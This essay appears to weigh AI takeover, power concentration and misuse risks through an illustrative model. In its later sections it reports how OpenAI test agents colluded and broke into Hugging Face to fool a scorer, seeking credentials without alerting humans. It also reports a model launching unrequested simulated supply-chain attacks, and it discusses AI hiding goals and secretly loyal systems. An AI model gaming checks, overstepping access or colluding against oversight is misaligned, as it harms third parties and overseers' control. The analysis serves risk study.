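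Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A twelvefold gain would be close to what Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires across 16 points. But the staff were using newer models, which presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would be smaller.

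The headline figure is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions partly because the details could help other companies go faster, though withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead.

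Cotra says that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within about a year, and Mowshowitz says that it points to fully self-improving AI in about the same time. A doubled pace doesn't establish either outcome. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. In the model, if companies share their improvements, the field as a whole can also pass that critical point when no single company does. A fast takeoff of that kind might leave nobody with a large lead, so it would raise *t* without raising *p* as much.

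Time horizons are the best-known public measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The model's 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

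Doublings may not represent equal amounts of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

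METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so this supports Cunningham and colleagues' suspicion that any acceleration may be narrow.

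In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

Adoption appears slower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

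Someone who gives most weight to METR's findings at Anthropic has reason to raise both *t* and *p*. Slow adoption elsewhere is a reason to raise *p* further, because it leaves a few companies with the most capable AI. Someone who gives most weight to Naam's data has reason to keep both low and, with *d* at 0.3, may rank misuse first.

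## Does it matter whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own?

A fast takeoff makes an AI takeover more likely only if some AI system would try to take over. Some people think few or no systems would. They expect advanced AI to remain a tool, without goals of its own that could go wrong, so their view doesn't depend on alignment being easy.

### Tools, task agents and lasting goals

A **tool**, such as a translation program, answers a question and then stops. A **task agent** gets a job, such as fixing software, and takes whatever steps it needs until the job is done or someone stops it. A **system with lasting goals** keeps working towards some outcome from one job to the next, whether or not anyone asked it to.

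The boundaries are blurred because agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as something that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. How much agency it has depends on how strongly it is directed at a goal, how intelligent it is, and what actions it can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but can't act on the world. Engineers can therefore make an AI system less agentic by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

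To take lasting control, a system has to overcome the people who object and then stop them from recovering. A tool would have finished its work by then. A task agent would do this only if its task required it or never ended. But an agent told to increase a company's profits, with no limit or end date, has something very close to a lasting goal, even though a person supplied it. Bengio and colleagues add that some people would be happy to see superintelligent AI replace humanity and might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself.

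Misuse and power concentration don't require AI systems with lasting goals. A tool that explains how to make a virus is enough for a terrorist. A would-be dictator needs task agents that follow orders, and he would be worse off if they had goals of their own. Task agents would also be enough for the gradual loss of control that worries Critch and Kulveit.

The illustrative model represents this belief as *g*, the chance that people build AI systems that pursue long-term goals and come to rely on them. The table varies *g* and *d*, the chance that such systems are misaligned, and keeps the other inputs at their baseline values.

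| *g* | *d* | AI takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 12% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 5.7% |

Lowering *g* from 0.8 to 0.2 moves takeover from first place to last, with *d* unchanged. In the bottom row, every goal-pursuing system is certain to be misaligned, but takeover still ranks last because people probably won't build one. So someone can think alignment is hopeless and still rank takeover below both human dangers. With *d* at 0.3, takeover ranks last if *g* is below about 0.38 and first if it is above about 0.61.

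The model treats *p*, the chance of power concentration in a world without a takeover, as independent of *g*. That is doubtful if *g* is low because AI never gets beyond answering questions, since a ruler couldn't staff an army with such systems. If *g* were 0.05 and *p* fell from 0.10 to 0.03, misuse would come first at 6%, ahead of power concentration at 3% and takeover at under 1%. So the order of the human risks also depends on why someone expects few goal-pursuing systems.

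### Drexler's services

The best-known argument that advanced AI doesn't need goals of its own is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler looked at how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks. Earlier writers had mostly imagined superintelligence as a mind that pursues its aims rationally. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates Drexler's idea with Google Translate. A superintelligent version might handle hundreds of languages and make better puns than any human translator, but it would still be a translation app.

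Drexler's services can together amount to general intelligence because one of them is the development of new services. When no existing system can do a task, the AI development service builds one that can. AI can also speed up AI research this way, with many specialized systems doing parts of the work and people setting the goals. AI could then improve at a runaway pace without any agent with the goal of improving itself. By the time anyone could easily build such an agent, the world would already have superintelligent services and less use for it.

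Drexler warned that even in this world, AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to develop dangerous agents. In the model, he has a reason for a low *g* but not for a low *u*, the chance of a misuse catastrophe, and this combination ranks takeover last.

AI development since then fits some of this picture badly. Companies now build many services on one large general model, which can translate a letter, write a program or work as an agent for days. Turning such a model from a tool into a task agent may take little more than different instructions and access to a computer.

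### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

An AI system might become dangerous even if nobody gives it a dangerous goal. The instrumental convergence argument is that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system can't finish its work if it is switched off, and it can usually work better with more money, knowledge and control over its surroundings. A capable planner will therefore tend to protect itself and gather power, even if its goal is only to keep a warehouse stocked.

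Bengio and colleagues explain why cooperation might not last. A system that can't yet overpower people has good reason to make a deal with them, or to hide goals they would object to, but the deal holds only while both sides need it. Bengio and colleagues compare it to nuclear deterrence, which keeps the peace because each country can destroy the other. If one side found a way to win safely, the threat of destruction would no longer deter it.

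Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals creates these incentives, but not that all goals do. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Writers who fear AI takeover often use this thesis to argue that a highly intelligent system needn't be kind. Drexler argues that, by the same reasoning, such a system can have a bounded goal. A system told to translate a page by noon, for example, has very little reason to acquire more resources.

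Other critics doubt that the word "goal" means the same thing for machines as for animals. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and include a deep impulse to survive, with the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition will give AI systems evolved drives, because the systems that gain influence will be the ones that spread. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine how far natural selection can explain the development of AI. In a later essay, *The Resource Frame* (published on AI Prospects), Drexler grants that selection also acts on AI but says the pressures differ from those that shaped living things.

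*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shows how much people can differ over this belief. The writer has "no doubt" that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, which amounts to a high *t*, the chance that a misaligned system succeeds. But he questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

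These objections are good reasons to think that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire for power. They are weaker against MIRI's argument that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks will behave as though it had goals, because that argument doesn't require the system to have desires. The disagreement then depends on what kind of training companies will choose.

### Can people choose to build AI without goals?

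Bengio and colleagues think AI systems can be built without goals of their own, and that the danger of agents makes this urgent. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how probable each answer is. Today's language models learn partly by imitating what people write. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote it, so it could explain lies without learning to lie.

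A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. Forecasting that a candidate will win an election might help her win it, and a system that learned to make its forecasts come true would be secretly acting on the world. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also expect more computing power to make such a system more accurate and safer, because its training would have a single correct solution. For agents, they argue that more computing power makes a loss of control more likely and more harmful.

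They want Scientist AI to help human researchers and to act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. The guardrail would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and block those that are too risky. In the model, using Scientist AI instead of agents would lower *g*, while using it as a guardrail would lower *t*.

Neither use requires giving an agent the right goals, a problem Bengio and colleagues consider difficult and maybe even intractable. They think *d* is high and propose to reduce the danger through the other terms. If their plan succeeded, takeover could rank lower while aligning agents remained just as hard.

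Bengio and colleagues warn that people could still misuse a Scientist AI. Someone could ask it how to build a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. They propose security measures and laws to prevent this, so their plan depends on institutions as well as engineering.

### Will companies build agents anyway?

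Bengio and colleagues fear that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has invested so far. Armed forces want systems that give them an advantage over rivals. Commercial and military competition both favor AI that can act without waiting for a person, even if everyone would be safer without such systems. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination could change this.

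Drexler expected less pressure to build general-purpose agents, because he thought they offered nothing valuable that a collection of services couldn't provide. He also thought competition gave people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A general who gets superb plans from an AI planning service can still choose between them himself. Drexler's argument is stronger for society as a whole than for any one person, because an agent that could make money by any means, with almost no supervision, would be worth a great deal to its owner even if it added nothing to the economy.

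Since then, companies have clearly wanted task agents. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents, and it wrote in its technical report on the attack described below that long, persistent work is crucial for solving complex tasks. But most customers who want a program fixed don't want an agent that carries on with its own project afterwards. Demand makes task agents close to certain, but it leads to lasting goals only if the agents' owners set open-ended tasks or if training for persistence produces such goals by accident.

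### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant the agents to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

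Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces it to tasks that were probably impossible. The agents soon worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. Most joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

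Much of this looks like overzealous pursuit of an assigned task. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the attack a byproduct of trying to solve the tests, in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. This fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment.

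Other findings are harder to explain as a narrow focus on the task. The analysts tagged 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Some agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get results that would help others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and information that the group might find useful. Agents given an ordinary assignment had begun a general search for power, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

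The same behavior is evidence against one part of that argument. Bengio and colleagues worry most about systems that preserve themselves, but these agents sometimes volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. The group's project continued, however. One agent passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. A goal can therefore last longer than any agent that pursues it, so it is less reassuring that each agent works only on a limited task.

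The agents also recognized that what they were doing was out of bounds, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. A few declined, and some limited what they did for ethical reasons. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

OpenAI attributes some of this to training, which had sometimes rewarded the models involved for cheating and for probing the systems around them. A habit learned this way appears in every copy of a model, so hundreds of agents could act alike without sharing a plan beforehand. Whether such a habit counts as a goal depends partly on how the word is defined, so it is more useful to ask whether the habit would persist without the tests. The published evidence does not show any agent continuing the group's project after it had no test left to pass.

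Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training. They had too many records to read themselves, so most were read by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so its account of their motives may be too charitable.

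People who expect AI to remain a well-behaved service can point to another OpenAI finding. In a test the company built after the incident, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public product. This suggests that developers can strongly influence how far an agent goes, though the measurement is OpenAI's own. People who expect AI to have lasting goals can reply that the models were already capable of all this without those restraints, and that the next developer might not use them.

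OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", but its effect on the ranking depends on which belief changes. Someone who began with *g* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.3 might decide that persistent agents are more likely to develop lasting goals than she had thought, and raise *g* to 0.5. Takeover would rise from 3% to 7.5% and pass misuse, but not power concentration. Someone else with the same starting values might decide instead that such systems are harder to align, and double *d* to 0.6. Takeover would then rise to 6%, and the ranking would stay the same. If a third person made both changes, takeover would be 15% and rank first.

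## Does it matter whether AI helps attackers more than defenders?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without orders. If they had been obeying a criminal, they would have done what their user wanted, but Hugging Face would have been no better off. Its safety would have depended on whether AI helped its engineers more than it helped the criminal.

The offense-defense balance is how much money and effort attacking takes compared with defending. It doesn't depend on how hard AI is to align, because making a system more obedient helps both attackers and defenders. An obedient system will look for weaknesses in a hospital's network whether the request comes from staff who want to fix them or a gang that wants to extort money.

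In the illustrative model, the balance between attackers and defenders mainly affects *u*, the chance of a misuse catastrophe in a world without a takeover. Only *u* changes in the table.

| *u* | AI takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.06 (baseline) | 12% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.15 | 12% | 8.8% | 13.2% |

Misuse passes power concentration when *u* reaches 0.10 and passes takeover when it reaches about 0.14. Two people who both put the chance of misaligned systems at 0.3 could therefore rank misuse differently, one putting it first because they expect AI to favor attackers and the other putting it last because they don't.

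### Why the balance can change

Scholars of war often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a full wall, because an invader can go around it.

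They apply the same idea to software. A zero-day is a weakness that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program has *N* weaknesses, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten weaknesses and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

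| Weaknesses each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

AI that makes searching for weaknesses easier moves both sides down the table, which helps attackers at first and defenders later. The defenders' advantage lasts only if they can find most weaknesses faster than programmers add new ones. The attackers' early advantage may also be smaller than the table suggests. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, and a weakness the defender has also found is no use to the attacker.

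Other kinds of attack don't follow this pattern. A ship's defensive missiles sometimes miss, so if both sides double the number they fire, about twice as many attacking missiles get through. Growth on both sides eventually favors defenders if they can cover every point of attack and covering a point stops any attack there, but a ship probably can't fill the air around it with missiles.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks to later work, but their conditions suggest why biology could be harder to defend than software. A company can copy a software fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but someone has to make a vaccine, ship it and persuade people to take it. A virus copies itself, so each new victim costs the attacker nothing extra. Defenders would have to protect most of the population before or soon after a release, and the early period that favors attackers could last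 many years.

### A technology that nobody can defend against

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were gray partly because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a sheet of glass and a piece of metal had been enough to build one.

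His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or the world's economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. The danger comes from a small number of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

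A more destructive technology can count as a black ball even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a virus that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

Wider access can greatly raise the chance that someone releases such a virus. Suppose, for illustration, that each person able to make it has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in any given year. If a thousand people can make it, the chance of a release is about 0.1% a year. If AI raises that number to a million, the chance is about 63%. AI could do this without changing anybody's motives or disobeying a user.

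Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general remedy includes real-time surveillance of nearly everyone, everywhere. In the model, that would lower *u*, but it could make power concentration more likely, since the surveillance would greatly help whoever ran it stay in power.

The best reply to Bostrom is historical. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that new weapons rarely give attackers a lasting advantage, though people have often predicted that they would. Part of his evidence is a long-run graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend. Another essay, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, compares the fear that the balance will be badly upset to predictions in the early 2000s that civilization would collapse as oil ran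 out. The comparison works if successful attacks lead people to spend more on defense, much as high oil prices led companies to look for more oil.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the flat trend suggests some stability but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, yet no one has used them in war since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop someone who wanted everybody to die. The historical record is therefore better evidence about wars between states than about attacks by a small group with a virus, and a single exception to the trend would be enough for Bostrom's hypothesis to be true.

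### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, applies Bostrom's hypothesis to artificial superintelligence. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that people worry too much about whether such a system would escape human control. He thinks the basic danger is the power it would confer, whether humans or the machines themselves wield it. A system that understands nature deeply enough to cure diseases will also understand how to cause them.

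Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. One real cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian he quotes. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

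Alignment might lower *u* if it means more than obedience, since developers could train AI to refuse the cult's request. Nielsen thinks this protection won't last, because armed forces and some open-source developers won't accept the limits placed on consumer chatbots, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. He cites a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents.

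Nielsen goes further and says that alignment work can make matters worse. Controllable systems are easier to sell, so making AI more controllable also speeds up its development, and dangerous capabilities arrive before institutions are ready for them. In the model, alignment work would lower *d*, the chance that AI systems are misaligned, but raise *u*.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much alignment work lowers *d* and how much it raises *u*. If it halved *d* from 0.3 to 0.15, takeover would fall from 12% to 6%. To cancel that gain, the same work would have to double *u* from 0.06 to about 0.12. Nielsen doesn't estimate either effect. Companies under competitive pressure might also build superintelligence almost as quickly without the alignment researchers, in which case alignment work would have little effect on *u*.

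Nielsen considers the best skeptical reply to be that society will adapt. Governments can control the equipment that makes DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and use their own superintelligent systems to catch would-be attackers. People have handled thousands of earlier inventions by fixing problems as they arose. Nielsen expects this to work for a while and then fail, because superintelligence may improve faster than institutions can respond and some simple weapons are very hard to defend against.

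Nielsen suspects that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. An acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and he says that in a long exchange neither of them could prove their case. He attributes the disagreement to their different backgrounds and the intuitions these gave them. Nothing they could learn about aligning AI would settle it, because they disagree about what nature makes possible.

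### Buterin's case for building defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people can deliberately shift the balance between attack and defense. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for faster work on technologies that protect people, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. He expects democratic and decentralized societies to do best where defense is easy, because when attack is easy, someone can offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently.

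Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this idea to the scenario's bleaker ending, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. He objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful in the story while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels, he writes, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

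Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, quickly telling people they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut transmission by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so this would be about enough to stop measles from spreading.

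The result depends heavily on how widely people adopt the measures. If better air only halved transmission and faster warnings cut it by a factor of 1.5, the total reduction would be a factor of 4.5, and each case of a disease like measles would still lead to about three more. A designed virus might also be harder to detect than the diseases Buterin has in mind, though he expects real-time sequencing to catch new diseases early.

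Buterin argues that even a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI from biological war if it already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that defenders would win outright. This supports a lower *t*, the chance that misaligned systems succeed in taking control, but it doesn't apply to a cult that wants to die. The defenses themselves would still help against both. If they cut *t* from 0.5 to 0.2 and *u* from 0.06 to 0.02, takeover would fall to 4.8% and misuse to 1.9%. Power concentration would then rank first at 9.5%, and it would stay there unless the defenses also made it harder for anyone to dominate.

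The strongest objection to this plan is that if AI systems design the vaccines, sensors and software repairs, and the best of those systems are secretly working together against people, they could design them badly. Buterin's plan therefore needs several capable AI systems that don't collude. He makes a similar point about physical security, which he says must not consist entirely of "puppets" of the leading AI. Alignment difficulty thus has some indirect effect on the balance between attackers and defenders, because defenders need AI they can trust, while an attacker who only wants destruction can use a less reliable system.

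Buterin was most persuaded by a different criticism of his earlier work, that superintelligence might arrive before anyone had finished the defenses. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could carry hardware that stops them from running unless three international bodies sign a weekly authorization. He also warns that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers military developers the most likely source of a disaster.

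### What the 2026 evidence measures

Tests of AI usually measure what a system can do, but the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how much that ability changes the resources each side needs.

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete simulated attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were off limits. The institute tested the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

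The jump is strong evidence that attacks are getting easier for anyone who can use such a model without safeguards. It is also some evidence about misalignment, since no one asked for the attacks. It is weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, because the test didn't measure how much the same model would help the targets' owners find and repair their weaknesses first.

Security firms see both effects. zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic software, describes the first two known attacks on working systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, a way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Both attacks exploited a setup mistake that auditors usually don't check for but a very simple AI prompt can find. Friendly hackers carried out one of them to rescue about $1.5 million. The firm's own AI-assisted search found real weaknesses in software from Cloudflare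 and others. The mistakes were easy to find for whichever side looked first, which is what Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula predicts when defenders have left gaps. The firm sells audits, though, so it has an interest in telling the story this way.

Barak expects AI to favor defense in cybersecurity, and Buterin expects the same in the long run. Buterin argues that AI will make it much easier to write mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended (Bankless, 2026). He adds that a proof can rest on a wrong assumption or miss part of the system that an attacker can reach.

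In biology, the best evidence is a randomized trial. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made no difference or even reduced success.

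The trial suggests that in mid-2025 the difficulty of laboratory work still stopped most amateurs. Models have improved a lot since then, and the trial didn't include trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they already have the practical skills. It also didn't measure how much AI helps the people who make vaccines and detect outbreaks, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders gained more.

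The balance also depends on how soon attackers get models that developers can no longer monitor or restrict, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A gap remained in September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. These are general scores, and the gap in cyber or biological skill could be larger or smaller.

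Buterin sees some danger in keeping AI closed, because defenders need good models too and because a single actor with a long lead is hard to oppose. Open models could therefore lower the risk of power concentration while raising the risk of misuse.

A lag of a few months gives defenders a head start, if they use it. A software company could run the better model on its own code, fix what it finds and send out an update before criminals had a comparable model, although customers who put off the update would stay exposed. But a few months is far too short to vaccinate a population or improve the ventilation in a country's buildings. Someone whose estimate of *u* comes mostly from cyberattacks therefore has some reason to lower it because of the lag, while someone who worries mostly about engineered viruses has little.

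## How much depends on trust in governments and AI developers?

A head start helps defenders only if companies use it and governments let them. People who agree about how capable AI is and how hard it is to align can still expect very different behavior from the organizations in charge of it.

Trust here means an expectation about how companies and governments will behave, and it matters in two places in the illustrative model. The care people take over alignment affects *d*, the chance that AI systems are misaligned. What people would do with AI that obeys them affects *p*, the chance of power concentration in a world without a takeover. These behaviors don't always go together, since a company could be meticulous about safety and still abuse its power, or cut corners on safety without any ambition to abuse power.

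### How much care will an easy problem get?

Hubinger expects people to succeed if alignment is no harder than building a steam engine. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens assumes the same difficulty but expects failure unless governments and AI developers take extinction risk more seriously.

They may not mean the same thing by "steam engine". Dickens imagines an inventor in 1765 who has seen only steam-powered water pumps and has never heard of brakes. He has to build a steam-powered vehicle, and he dies if the first one is faulty. Similarly, techniques that aligned one AI model might fail on a far more capable successor because of problems the developers could have fixed with more time. But real inventors could learn from their failures. Someone who gets only one attempt has a harder problem, so this case arguably belongs at a harder point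 on Olah's scale.

Dickens's other case, in which a developer skips the work for fear of a competitor, depends entirely on how the developer behaves. He thinks a sufficiently cautious company would avoid that mistake, but that no leading company has credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came. Hubinger also takes this pressure into account. He wants to work on the hard parts of alignment now, instead of leaving them to future AI researchers, partly because a race might leave no time later. He adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, so when he writes that "we" can handle the easy version, he may mean people like them. He could be right about them even if Dickens is right about the industry.

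The difference matters because one careless developer may be enough to produce a misaligned system. Suppose five developers build systems that pursue long-term goals, and each independently has a 2% chance of ending up with a misaligned one. The chance that at least one developer fails is just under 10%. If one of the five is hasty and has a 55% chance of failure instead, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 58%, even though the other four remain at 2%. The next table rounds these two totals to 0.1 and 0.6 and keeps the model's other inputs at their baseline values.

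| Expected care | *d* | AI takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are careful | 0.1 | 4% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| One is reckless | 0.6 | 24% | 7.6% | 4.6% |

Takeover goes from last place to first, although the engineering problem is the same in both rows. The calculation may overstate the risk in the reckless case, because the careful developers' AI might help contain a rogue system, which would lower *t*, the chance that a misaligned system succeeds. A government could also force the fifth developer to meet the others' standards. Someone who distrusts AI companies can therefore still expect *d* to be low if they trust regulators to act in time.

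### Who could use obedient AI to seize power?

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from rulers needing people's cooperation, because machines could replace their soldiers, officials and workers. Strikes would then lose much of their force, and a ruler could eventually replace his own supporters as well.

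They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state gets the armed forces and the civil service to use AI systems that put his orders above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** The chief executive of an AI company has its systems trained to serve him while they appear to serve everyone. If AI does most of the work of building the next generation, each generation can pass the loyalty on, until armies and ministries are using systems that answer to him.
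- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best AI to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy, which might let them win without starting from a position of strength.

People who distrust presidents will worry most about open loyalty, while those who distrust chief executives will worry most about secret loyalty. Exclusive access could help either a president or a chief executive.

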